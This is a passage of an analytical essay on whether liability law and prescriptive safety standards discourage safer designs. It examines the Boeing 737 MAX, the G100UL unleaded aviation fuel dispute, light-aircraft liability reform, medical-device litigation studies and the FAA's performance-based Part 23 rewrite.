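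Competition, as well as certification, gave Boeing a reason to keep the 737. Airbus had already begun selling a version of its A320 with new engines, and Boeing could offer a competing aircraft sooner by updating an existing one than by designing another. Certification and training rules rewarded Boeing for keeping old features, but Boeing might have updated the 737 even without those rules.

### What Congress did about the alerts

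In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA two years to finish certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. After that, the agency could approve a new type only if it had one. The deadline threatened two versions of the MAX that were not yet certified, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10.

Boeing and its supporters argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same cockpit, since many would fly more than one version. This is a reasonable argument for keeping an old design, but it gets stronger with every aircraft sold, so it could justify keeping the design indefinitely.

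In December 2022 Congress exempted applications filed before the 2020 law. In return it required every MAX to have a further source of data on the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and aircraft already in service must have them within three years of the certification. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the start of 2026, so neither period had begun.

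The compromise follows the same pattern as the FAA's treatment of Cirrus's parachutes, where adding a device to a standard design was easier than replacing part of it.

### Boeing's liability

The type certificate did not protect Boeing from paying for the crashes. In 2021 it accepted liability for compensatory damages in the lawsuits over the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Earlier that year it had agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training the MAX required.

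The 737 is poor evidence for premise 1. Boeing kept the old features because they saved it money on certification and training, and there is little sign that it expected them to be easier to defend in court. The prospect of heavy liability didn't lead it to choose differently either, perhaps because it underestimated the danger.

Boeing's deception also makes it harder to blame the changed product rule alone. The rule gave the company a reason to minimise the differences between the MAX and earlier 737s, but the FAA could have required more training if Boeing's pilots had told it the truth.

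### An approved fuel that few airports sell

Most small piston-engine aircraft burn 100LL, a leaded petrol. The lead prevents knocking, a form of uncontrolled combustion that can destroy an engine. The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) puts American consumption at about 180 million gallons in 2023. An unleaded fuel cannot meet the ASTM specification for 100LL, so its developer must either obtain a new specification or do without one.

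General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) chose to write its own specification for its unleaded fuel, G100UL. It spent 13 years developing the fuel, according to AVweb's *GAMI Unleaded Avgas Approved For GA Piston Fleet (Updated)*. The FAA accepted GAMI's specification, and in September 2022 it approved the fuel through supplemental type certificates covering a long list of engines and aeroplanes, but no helicopters.

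This approval leaves out information a fuel seller might want. The FAA says the applicant does not have to show that its fuel performs as well as 100LL. The agency does not consider whether the fuel is compatible with the trucks, hoses and storage tanks used to deliver it, and the applicant keeps the test data. Another route, called fleet authorisation, does cover the supply chain. The FAA runs the tests for this route with advice from manufacturers and fuel companies, and the fuel must have an ASTM specification.

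GAMI's manufacturing partner, Vitol, has made more than a million gallons of G100UL. By summer 2026, four airports were selling it, while about 3,200 reported selling 100LL.

### The order of 30 May 2025

The dispute over whether more airports should sell G100UL reached a California court in *Center for Environmental Health v. Aerodynamic Aviation*. The centre, a campaign group, had sued fuel sellers in 2011 under a state law that requires warnings about toxic chemicals. The case ended in 2014 with a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. The sellers agreed to supply the lowest-lead fuel that was "approved for aviation use" and commercially available to them in large enough quantities to meet customer demand. The centre had to prove that such a fuel existed.

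In January 2025 the Center for Environmental Health (CEH) asked the Alameda County Superior Court to make 17 companies sell the unleaded fuel G100UL. Judge Chatterjee refused in the *Order Denying Motion of CEH to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment* (2025).

Aircraft and engine manufacturers, who were not parties to the case, supplied much of the evidence against the motion. Piper said it could not judge whether the fuel was safe in its aircraft without an ASTM standard and GAMI's technical data. Diamond said it would approve a new fuel only if the fuel had an ASTM production specification and the engine makers' approval. Aviat had been unable to evaluate how the fuel affected its aircraft. Most of these companies were saying that they did not know whether the fuel was safe, but Cirrus had run its own tests and reported damage to the sealant in its fuel tanks.

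The two sides also disagreed about how many aircraft the FAA's approval left out. A manufacturers' association said about 17% of the fleet, while GAMI said less than 3%. The sellers' brief, Hogan Lovells' *Settling Defendants' Opposition to Motion to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment*, gives the numbers behind the higher estimate: 2,900 helicopters, 3,000 light sport aircraft and 30,000 experimental aircraft, many of them home-built. Without the experimental aircraft, the 17% falls to just under 3%, so the disagreement is almost entirely about them. GAMI was probably closer to the truth on this point, because the FAA says owners of experimental aircraft can decide whether a fuel is suitable.

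The judge did not settle the figure. He took "approved for aviation use" to mean approved for every type of aircraft in the fleet, which ruled out G100UL because helicopters could not use it. Helicopters made up only about 1.5% of the fleet, but police and emergency services depended on them. Many airports had a single tank for aviation petrol, and a second would cost between $300,000 and $900,000. Federal law also generally required airports that had taken federal money to keep selling 100LL.

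The Alameda County Superior Court held that a fuel is commercially available only if there is substantial demand for it, which requires a general consensus in the industry that it is safe, compatible and effective. The court found no such consensus on G100UL, because manufacturers opposed it and it had no ASTM standard. The judge said he did not have to decide whether G100UL had caused the damage that manufacturers and pilots reported. He left the centre free to try again as the evidence developed.

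This may be a fair reading of the settlement, but it gave the manufacturers great influence over the result, because their reluctance to approve the fuel became evidence that nobody would want it. The Center for Environmental Health complained that the sellers had never asked their customers whether they would buy the fuel.

The order is therefore weak evidence that G100UL is unsafe. It is also limited evidence that the missing ASTM standard kept the fuel off the market, because even with a standard, G100UL would have failed the judge's test until the FAA approved it for helicopters.

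### Why the sellers wanted a standard

The National Air Transportation Association (NATA), which represents fuel distributors and airport fuel sellers, argued that without an ASTM standard, sellers had no assurance against liability for selling G100UL. This was the argument closest to the critics' claim about safe harbours. AVweb's *NATA Challenges GAMI's Assertion Of 'Commercial Availability' of G100UL* quotes NATA as saying that the FAA does not compensate anyone in the supply chain for damage a fuel causes.

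But an ASTM standard does not entitle sellers to compensation either. Courts usually treat compliance only as evidence of care, so a seller that complied could still lose. The standard provides tests for each batch of fuel and a review by outside experts, which might prevent an accident and would help the seller's defence if one happened.

The missing standard also affected warranties. Hogan Lovells argued that pilots who used G100UL risked losing warranty cover from manufacturers that had not approved it. A pilot with a damaged engine might then sue whoever sold the fuel. Vitol said it had about $1 billion of liability insurance, but the brief argued that its sales terms appeared to limit product liability cover to the greater of $250,000 or the price of the fuel. These are claims by lawyers trying to win a case, though the FAA also lists gaps in fuel sellers' insurance as a barrier to unleaded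 fuel.

A fuel seller has little reason to accept even a small extra risk, because it earns roughly as much from unleaded fuel as from 100LL, and the benefits of removing lead go mostly to people who live near airports. Aircraft manufacturers also have little reason to approve a new fuel, since they earn nothing from selling it and may share the blame if something goes wrong. In 2012 an FAA advisory committee recommended finding a way to reduce manufacturers' liability for approving new fuels.

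GAMI could have reduced these worries by sharing its data, but it offered technical information to manufacturers only if they kept their findings confidential. Lycoming, which makes many of the engines in small aircraft, objected that this condition would stop it from warning the FAA or the public about a danger. AVweb's *GAMI's Braly Cites Further Evidence in Forum Supporting G100UL* reports that GAMI's co-founder George Braly said the company avoided ASTM partly because it feared theft of its intellectual property.

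That fear is understandable, because a company that discloses its evidence may help its competitors. But manufacturers had good reason to refuse terms that could prevent them from reporting a safety problem. The judge thought GAMI's secrecy might be a rational business decision, but found that it had prevented the industry from checking the fuel properly.

### Leaks, paint and sealant

Cirrus's tests are the most serious evidence against G100UL. The company reported that laboratory and aircraft tests, coordinated with FAA representatives, had shown damage to tank sealant that could make an aircraft unsafe to fly. The FAA says the cause is still hard to determine, because the preparation of the surface under the sealant may matter as well as the fuel's chemistry.

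A California mechanic, Luvara, tested G100UL on paint and on the rubber rings that seal fuel systems. The fuel damaged the paint under some conditions, and new nitrile rings swelled beyond their permitted limits after five or six days in it. Luvara saw neither problem with 100LL, according to AVweb's *California Mechanic's Tests Show G100UL Paint, Nitrile O-Ring Damage Under Some Circumstances*. GAMI responded with a ten-day simulation of a slow leak and found no paint damage, according to General Aviation News' *GAMI tests show G100UL does not damage paint* (2025). However, GAMI recommends replacing nitrile parts with ones made of other materials, which suggests that the concern about the rings has some basis.

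The reports from aircraft owners are harder to interpret. Several owners of Mooney aircraft reported leaks after using G100UL. AVweb's *Mooney Operators Report Leakage, Paint Issues After Using G100UL* explains that these aircraft hold fuel directly inside the wing and rely on sealant that may be decades old. Braly said that some of the aircraft had been leaking for years before G100UL existed. He acknowledged that his fuel could be "more aggressive", but said that some blends of 100LL were also more prone to causing damage. In another case, AVweb's *Textron Keeps G100UL Off Approved Fuel List, Wants More Testing* reported that a leak in a test aircraft came from a failed patch on a 46-year-old bladder tank, not from G100UL.

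Old tanks leak with any fuel, so a list of leaks cannot show how much risk G100UL adds. A better test would expose the same materials to G100UL and 100LL under the same conditions. The FAA is now paying for tests of this kind on all three candidate unleaded fuels.

An ASTM standard would not have guaranteed a trouble-free fuel. UL94, an earlier unleaded fuel, had an ASTM standard and approval from several manufacturers, but in October 2023 the University of North Dakota reported that parts of the engine valves were wearing away in aircraft that used it. Lycoming later found that the fuel might contribute to the wear under certain conditions.

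UL94's ASTM standard did not make it widely available either. The fuel could serve more than 70% of the piston fleet, but only 36 airports sold it in early 2025, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). In prices collected the previous summer, it averaged 68 cents a gallon more than 100LL. High-performance engines could not use it, which made it a poor choice for an airport with one tank. Papaefstathiou (2026), in *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, blames the delay partly on engine makers' fear of liability, but also on refiners, pilots' lobbyists and regulators. Because UL94 spread slowly even with an ASTM standard, the lack of one probably explains only part of G100UL's failure.

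### The fuels in late 2026

G100UL's competitors have since moved ahead of it on standards. In September 2025, Swift Fuels obtained an ASTM production specification for 100R, its 100-octane unleaded fuel. *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to the fuel's approval in July 2026. A third fuel, from LyondellBasell and VP Racing, has a specification for test fuel and is going through fleet authorisation. General Aviation News (2026) reported that it had passed materials tests by Cirrus, Piper and Textron, so at least some of the manufacturers that rejected G100UL will work with a new fuel if they can examine it.

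None of the three developers currently supports mixing its fuel with another unleaded fuel. Ryan (2026) notes in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* that the FAA has postponed a full national schedule until it has more test results, probably in late 2027. Congress wants leaded fuel gone by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska.

G100UL's legal position could also worsen. The FAA is considering whether its future rule on unleaded fuel should recognise only industry consensus standards. GAMI would then need such a standard to keep selling G100UL lawfully, even though the FAA approved the fuel without one. The agency says every developer has enough time to obtain one. Such a rule would make a voluntary private standard a legal requirement, and GAMI's competitors, who take part in ASTM's process, would have some influence over whether G100UL met it.

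### Two different failures

The 737 MAX supports premise 3 more strongly than G100UL does. Boeing had clear financial reasons to keep old features, and the changed product rule let it do so. GAMI did develop an alternative fuel, G100UL, and the FAA approved it. Manufacturers and fuel sellers then resisted it because they worried about damage, warranties and lawsuits. Making FAA approval cheaper might have changed Boeing's decision, but it would have done little for GAMI.

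On premise 4, the MAX shows that an old design can be dangerous when a company modifies it and regulators miss the consequences. But a new aircraft from Boeing might not have been safer, since it would have brought new systems and new opportunities for mistakes.

The fuel case may eventually give a clearer answer. If the FAA's tests show that G100UL damages sealant much more than 100LL does, the manufacturers' caution will have kept a real hazard out of most aircraft. If the two fuels perform similarly, that caution will have led aircraft to burn more lead in the meantime. At the maximum concentration that the 2014 settlement allowed, 180 million gallons of 100LL contain about 380 tonnes of lead. G100UL could not have replaced all of that fuel immediately, because Vitol's first million or so gallons would cover only about two days of national demand.

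## Measured effects on innovation and safety

Two cases cannot show how often the law keeps a safer design off the market. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing large numbers of aircraft, medical devices and patents before and after a change in liability or regulation. Most of these changes made it easier or harder to sue everyone in an industry, whatever design they used. Studies of such changes measure the effects of the general level of liability, but do not show whether the law favours firms that follow a standard.

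### Testimony from makers of light aircraft

*Solving America's General Aviation Crisis* (Shea, 1995) reports that American manufacturers built more than 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 900 in 1991. Cessna stopped making single-engine piston aircraft in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

Peterman blamed product liability. He reported that paperwork for lawsuits took up 20% of engineers' time in some cases. Companies became wary of joint research with universities because academics they had worked with sometimes testified against them later. At least one manufacturer removed advice from its manuals on how a pilot without instrument training could keep control after straying into cloud. Lawyers had argued that the advice encouraged such pilots to fly in bad weather.

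If that is right, fear of lawsuits removed information that might have saved lives. But Peterman was defending an industry that wanted relief from lawsuits, and he chose the examples. His figure for litigation costs, 51% of engineering spending, comes from a company he did not name, and it may exaggerate the trend. Lawsuits can concern any engine a company has ever sold, while its engineering budget depends largely on what it is selling now. When sales collapse, that percentage rises even if the lawsuits cost no more.

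Peterman's account is almost entirely about the general level of liability. The exception is the claim over controls that a company had moved to match an FAA recommendation. Peterman did not report whether the claim succeeded or how many claims the controls' old position had attracted.

Airliner makers seem to have worried about lawsuits too. Cosgrove quotes a letter in which one manufacturer urged its engineers to keep writing to each other about safety problems despite the risk of litigation. The company first sent the letter in 1975 and reissued it periodically.

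### The General Aviation Revitalization Act

Congress responded to the industry's decline with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. The Act bars most product liability claims over an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once it is 18 years old, unless it was carrying passengers on a scheduled service. Installing a replacement part starts a new 18-year period for that part.

The Act protects any design of the right age, whether it met every FAA rule to the letter or needed an equivalent level of safety finding, so its effects cannot show whether premise 1 holds. Shea's plan would have come closer to a test. He proposed first passing a law that let compliance with the FAA's design rules block nearly all claims over defective designs, and then modernising the rules. Congress never adopted the plan.

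In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used the 18-year limit on suing manufacturers to study accidents. A manufacturer can do little about an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accidents when the right to sue disappears must come from owners and pilots. Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from a registry of more than 210,000 and followed them from 1982 to 2003, controlling for age, model and year of manufacture.

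The study found that aircraft had fewer accidents once nobody could sue the manufacturer. The estimated drop was about 11% in the working paper and 13.6% in the published version, according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). About one aircraft in 135 had an accident in a typical year, so the published estimate means roughly one fewer accident a year per 1,000 aircraft.

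The result held in several checks in the working paper. The fall was similar for aircraft that reached 18 after the Act passed and those that were already older. When Helland and Tabarrok pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no effect. A comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft showed a fall of about 15%, but that could have been chance.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from people flying less. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying fell much more steeply. These figures come from a survey that covered only two years after the Act.

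This is good evidence that liability can make a product's users less careful, but it is almost no help in judging premise 3. The method works only because the designs could not change. The method would also miss any harm that takes longer to appear. For example, a manufacturer that knows its liability will end after 18 years has slightly less reason to design a wing that lasts 40 years.

### New aircraft after the Act

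Lawsuits fell after the Act. In 1997 Cessna's general counsel estimated that the company was facing fewer than half as many new lawsuits each year as in the five years before it. Helland and Tabarrok reported that Cessna and Beech began making light aircraft again, that a reorganised Piper returned to the market in 1995, and that production across the industry rose substantially. The American economy was also growing strongly in those years, so the Act may not be the only cause of the recovery.

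The companies that returned to the market sold mainly old designs. Cessna resumed production with updated versions of models it had sold for decades, including the 172. The most unusual new design of the period came from Cirrus, which had no fleet of ageing certified aircraft to attract lawsuits, so the Act gave it little direct help. This suggests that liability for old aircraft affected whether companies sold aircraft at all more than it affected which designs they chose.

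Flying can become more dangerous when fewer new aircraft are sold. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argued that rising liability costs between 1976 and 1986 cut sales of new light aircraft by 90% and left pilots flying older ones. They estimated that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built aircraft, which had more accidents.

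If these estimates are right, heavy liability made flying more dangerous, although it was meant to make it safer. But Nelson and Drews attribute an enormous fall in sales to liability alone, when the early 1980s also brought a recession and high interest rates. Their estimate also concerns the overall cost of liability, not the effect of prescriptive standards on design. An owner who keeps a 30-year-old Cessna because new aircraft are too expensive has not lost a safer design to a prescriptive standard, because the new aircraft might have been the same model.

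### Lawsuits and medical inventions

Research on medicine gives a more mixed picture of how liability affects new technology. Several American states have capped the damages that juries can award for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. In *Punishing Robots*, a review that includes their own earlier work, the economists Galasso and Luo (2019) reported that a cap reduced medical device patenting in a state by an average of 15%, based on data from 1985 to 2005. If liability discouraged invention, a cap would be expected to increase patenting.

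The 15% fall in patents was largest in the fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits want monitors and diagnostic equipment that help them avoid mistakes. When a cap on damages makes lawsuits cheaper, doctors want less of this equipment, so companies invent less of it. The number of the most important patents did not fall, so the loss to patients may have been smaller than the 15% figure suggests.

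Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research. The relationship reversed only at very high insurance costs. This is a correlation, and companies with complicated products may need both more insurance and more research.

Liability can also stop innovation, as it did with medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the raw material and earned only a few thousand dollars from these implants. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

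DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo estimate in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* that patenting of implants fell about 35% relative to patenting of other medical devices. Congress exempted most suppliers of implant materials from liability in 1998.

The implant case shows how strongly liability can deter a company that earns little from a risky product. Fuel sellers were in a similar position with G100UL. But DuPont had won its cases without special protection for compliance, and it withdrew because winning was expensive. A rule that let courts dismiss the cases early might have solved that problem, but a safe harbour that the company had to prove at trial would not have.

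Neither patent study tests premise 4, because patent counts don't distinguish excellent implants from dangerous ones. Galasso and Luo accept that some of the missing implants might have been harmful.

#### Why a safer scanner stayed on the shelf

Galasso and Luo also describe a safer technique that companies left unused for commercial reasons. Makers of CT scanners, which use X-rays, had long known of a way to process the images that could cut the radiation dose by as much as 80% to 90% in some uses. But the method needed far more computing and produced images that looked unfamiliar to radiologists. Doctors wanted speed and sharp pictures, so the companies kept the standard method for 30 years.

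In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital admitted that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The FDA concluded that the scanners' makers had not broken its rules, and courts cleared them of liability because hospitals had set up the machines wrongly. The manufacturers still revived the old technique. Over the next six years, patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled relative to those for other X-ray imaging technologies.

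In 2008, these companies' neglect of a safer method might have seemed to support premise 3. They later adopted the method after heavy publicity, without being found liable. This case fits Cosgrove's claim that reputation matters more than lawsuits fairly well.

#### New products during a lawsuit

A larger study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), covers 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. When patients brought a major set of lawsuits over one type of device, the company they sued became about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted seven years on average. Competitors that sold the same type of device also became less likely to apply, but the drop was only about half as large.

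The companies that were sued kept inventing, filing as many patents as before, and their applications recovered about two years after the lawsuits ended. One likely reason for the delay is that patients' lawyers can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a case.

Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits seemed to delay new medical devices, even apart from the effect of the underlying device problems. Dangerous products attract lawsuits, so they had to separate the two effects. They could do this because from 1999 to 2019 the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database that the public could not see, and lawsuits followed the public reports but not the hidden ones.

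Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits seemed safer, since a smaller share of their problem reports involved death or injury. But Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk to a patient.

This is the best evidence that lawsuits can keep a company selling an old design. It supports a version of premise 3 in which the delay lasts for years but not forever. It does not show that companies keep old designs because those designs comply with a standard, since a company with an unusual device would have the same reason to delay a redesign.

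### Protection that depends on federal approval

Medical devices are also a rare test of liability protection that depends on approval, because the 2008 *Riegel* ruling protects devices with full FDA approval much more than those with only a clearance.

In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after *Riegel* relative to approvals in low-risk ones. Galasso and Luo found that the rate of lawsuits over fully approved devices fell after the ruling relative to that for high-risk devices with a clearance. Lawsuits also no longer seemed to delay new products among fully approved devices.

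These findings show that manufacturers respond to legal protection, which is part of premise 3, but they don't show a bias towards standard designs, because *Riegel* protects unusual devices too. More approvals could mean that fear of lawsuits had been keeping valuable products from patients, or that companies became more willing to sell risky ones.

#### Taking the protection away

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied medical devices that lost a safe harbour. Class II devices usually need clearance from the FDA, while makers of Class I devices generally only have to register. In 1996 and 1998 the FDA moved many types of device from Class II to Class I. Their makers no longer had to obtain clearance, so they could no longer use it as a defence in court.

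Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that the FDA had not moved. Reports of hospitalisation fell by 61% to 71%, and patents were about twice as likely to mention safety. The improvement was greater at large companies. Rogers attributes this to liability, since a small company can escape a large damages award by going bankrupt.

In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 other device types from Class II to Class I. Most had little legal protection to lose, and Rogers found no significant change in their safety. The comparison supports his argument that losing the safe harbour made the earlier devices safer.

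If Rogers is right, protection for compliance had made companies complacent, much as the critics suspect. This could simply be because a protected company has less reason to spend money on safety of any kind. His results do not show that companies avoided better designs because those designs would not comply.

The timing raises serious doubt about whether the change of class caused the improvement. The Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Lohr*, which Rogers acknowledges, weakened the protection for cleared devices in general, so devices that stayed in Class II also lost much of it. By the time the FDA moved the 1998 group, its makers may have had little protection left.

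The accident data also changed in 1996, when manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database. Rogers thinks this probably explains part of the large fall immediately afterwards. Reports from other sources fell too, which suggests that the change in the data doesn't explain the whole fall. Recalls also fell by about half, but the recall records begin only in 2000, and the two groups of devices did not diverge until about seven years after the regulatory change.

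I think the study makes it plausible that a safe harbour can weaken the incentive to improve a familiar product, but its evidence is not strong enough to estimate the size of the effect.

#### Taking the burden away

Rogers's other results concern the cost of proof. The FDA moved 12 types of device, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. In a survey of mostly young companies, bringing a device through full approval cost $75 million on average, compared with $24 million for a clearance. Rogers argues that legal protection changed little at the time, so most of the effect of the move should come from the cheaper and faster process.

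Patents and applications for new devices rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the measure and the comparison group. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their applications by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. Some of the early applications were for existing products, perhaps ones already sold in Europe, but patents kept rising for years.

The cost of approval therefore seems to have held back many more devices than the legal advantage of compliance did. The changes from Class II to Class I also suggest this. After the 2015 change, which removed the clearance process but added little liability, about five more new companies a year began patenting in each type of device. After the 1996 and 1998 changes, when companies also lost legal protection, the increase was about one company a year.

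Testing premise 4 requires knowing whether the additional devices were safe. Moving devices from Class III to Class II produced no consistent change in serious injuries, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggested more hospitalisations. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the health economist Fiedler described the injury results in an earlier version of the paper as mixed and noisy. The main figures count injuries per year, so they could rise just because more patients were using the devices.

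Rogers estimated that moving a device from Class III to Class II tended to make it riskier if the technology was less than about 30 years old, and safer if it was older. This makes sense, because people discover how a device can fail by using it. The exact cutoff is uncertain, since the estimate depends on a small number of device types.

This is probably the best available evidence on premise 4. It suggests that demanding proof is more worthwhile for a new technology than for an improvement to a familiar one. But the FDA chose devices it already thought needed less supervision, so the results don't reliably predict what would happen if it relaxed its rules for a completely new kind of implant.

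### Doctors, roads and buildings

Medical malpractice law offers another way to study protection for compliance, because it judges doctors largely by what other doctors do. Some states used to compare a doctor with others in the same area, then switched to a national standard. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, found that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national average.

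This result supports premise 3 more directly than the studies of damage caps do, because the law changed the standard that doctors had to meet, not just the damages for failing to meet it. Doctors moved towards whatever practice the law treated as normal. But they moved from one established practice to another, so the result does not show that they gave up better treatments of their own.

A safe harbour for doctors who follow written clinical guidelines might have a smaller effect than its supporters hope. Kachalia and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon and judged that such a rule would have changed the outcome of only about 1% of them. The review tests protection for compliance, but only by applying a hypothetical rule to past claims, and doctors might behave differently if they knew the rule existed.

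Road engineers sometimes say they keep to design manuals because they fear lawsuits. This is testimony, like Peterman's, and the effect of that fear is hard to separate from the effects of habit or limited budgets. The law also does not always favour standard designs. In California, a public body can be immune from claims over a road's design if it approved the plan in advance or if the plan followed standards it had already approved, so an unusual design can get the same protection through advance approval. Comparing roads built under such a rule with roads in states that protect only standard designs would be more informative than asking engineers what they fear.

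*Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation* (Oster and Quigley, 1977), the classic study for buildings, examined whether local building codes in the United States allowed four new techniques, including wider spacing between the wooden studs in some interior walls. Acceptance depended partly on the education of the chief building official, the size of local building firms and the strength of trade unions.

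This shows that a prescriptive code can delay the adoption of a technique for reasons largely unrelated to safety. But it concerns permission to build and does not measure liability. The techniques mainly saved money, so their slow spread is also weak evidence about safer designs.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would require researchers to vary how much liability protection firms get for complying with a standard, while holding the cost of approval and the general level of damages constant. They would then measure whether firms moved towards the standard design or away from it.

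Compliance with safety standards counts for much more in liability cases in Texas and Michigan than in Pennsylvania, but comparing these states may reveal little about how safe harbours affect aircraft design. An aircraft company sells the same design in all three, so a favourable rule in one affects only part of its liability and may not justify a redesign. Builders and doctors are better subjects because they usually work in one state. A state that introduced a safe harbour for builders who followed its code could be compared with its neighbours, provided that somebody recorded how often builders asked to use other methods.

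Researchers could test premise 1 more cheaply by describing the same accident to mock jurors and varying only whether the product had a standard design, an unusual design with the regulator's approval, or an unusual design without it. Viscusi ran a related experiment with judges in 1999. Galasso and Luo report that the judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. This somewhat supports premise 1, although a judge's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from a verdict. Insurers could also quote prices for covering each design, which would show what they expect courts to do.

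Premise 4 needs evidence on designs that a regulator kept off the market, which other countries can sometimes provide. If Europe allows a medical device that the FDA has not approved, researchers can compare its injuries per patient with those from the American alternative. They would have to include devices that failed and left the market, because omitting them would make the FDA look too strict. They would also have to allow for differences in patients and in how hospitals report injuries.

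## Standards written to leave room for alternatives

Regulators have to write rules before they have such evidence, and some have tried to keep the benefits of a standard without prescribing a design. They can write performance-based rules, or require every firm to argue that its product is safe. Legislators can also limit the legal protection that firms get by complying.

### The rewrite of Part 23

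In 2013 Congress told the FAA to replace its prescriptive rules for small aircraft with performance-based ones. The FAA published the new Part 23, known as Amendment 23-64, in December 2016, and it took effect the following August. It covers aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum takeoff weight of 19,000 pounds or less.

An advisory committee of manufacturers, trade associations and regulators had urged the change. It reported a prevailing view in the industry that the only way to reduce the business risk of certifying a new aircraft was to avoid novel designs and test methods. The committee blamed the approval process for this, rather than lawsuits. Its report is fairly direct testimony for premise 3, although many members stood to gain from more flexible rules.

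The rule on performance data, such as how much runway an aircraft needs, is an example of what changed. Both versions of the rule start from a standard temperature of 15°C at sea level.

| | Old rule (section 23.45) | New rule (section 23.2105) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures to cover | From standard to 30°C above standard | Any temperature within the aircraft's operating limits, above or below standard, that could reduce performance |
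| Data for a petrol-engined aircraft | Performance in heat | Performance in heat |
| Data for a battery-powered aircraft | Performance in heat | Performance in heat and in cold, if both could reduce it |

Even a performance-based rule can carry over assumptions about old technology. The FAA's old rule covered only high temperatures, which suited engines that lose power on hot days. Batteries may do worse in the cold, so an electric aircraft could have met the rule without anyone measuring its performance at low temperatures. The FAA's draft of the new performance-based rule kept the same limit until EASA and a group of trade associations objected.

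The FAA's new section 23.2150 requires that a single-engine aircraft not certified for aerobatics have no tendency to "inadvertently depart controlled flight". The FAA had in mind solutions ranging from full spin resistance to a stick pusher, a device that pushes the nose down before the wing stalls. Air Tractor, which makes crop-spraying aircraft, objected that compliance would be difficult to prove. The agency accepted that the lack of detail might make it harder, but said that more detail would rule out new solutions.

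A parachute like the one on the Cirrus SR20 helps only after the pilot has lost control, so it does not produce the result this rule requires. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) confirms that the agency will not count such systems towards compliance. This may be the right choice, because most loss-of-control accidents in small aircraft happen at low altitude, where a parachute may not have time to open. But the regulator still decides which designs can qualify when it chooses the required result. A rule that required occupants to survive a loss of control would have let parachutes compete with better wings.

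### Whether consensus standards become the new prescription

Rules this general need detailed methods for showing compliance, and ASTM's committee F44 on general aviation aircraft writes most of them. According to *Aviation Certification* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, the committee includes FAA staff, foreign regulators, manufacturers and trade groups. They vote on each standard, and the FAA then decides whether to accept it. In *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), the FAA accepted F44's standards, with some changes of its own, as the basis for complying with 65 sections of Part 23. A company can also propose its own method, or use the old prescriptive rules except where the rewrite raised the level of safety.

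Abbott Aerospace, an engineering company, told the FAA that the ASTM standards would become "de facto law" because they were the only realistic path to a certificate. The FAA replied that nobody had to use them. But it conceded that once internationally accepted methods were available, manufacturers might be reluctant to bypass them unless they had an innovative process or technology the methods did not cover.

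Companies with such technology are the ones that matter for premise 2, and the accepted standards help them least. The FAA warns in its 2026 list that these standards are for traditional aircraft, "not for novel designs", which need separate evaluation. AOPA's *Understanding Part 23 Rewrite* illustrated the new system with a hypothetical ASTM standard for battery and fuel-cell propulsion, which any company could use once the FAA had accepted it. Under the agency's list in November 2026, FAA staff still had to decide the criteria for electrically powered aircraft.

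Abbott was therefore wrong about the law but largely right about the cost. A novel design still needs its own proof, while a conventional one can rely on work a committee has already done. The main improvement comes after the first approval, because the FAA can now accept the method once and let later applicants use it immediately. Under the old rules, it might have had to issue a special condition or make an equivalent level of safety finding each time a company used the same new feature.

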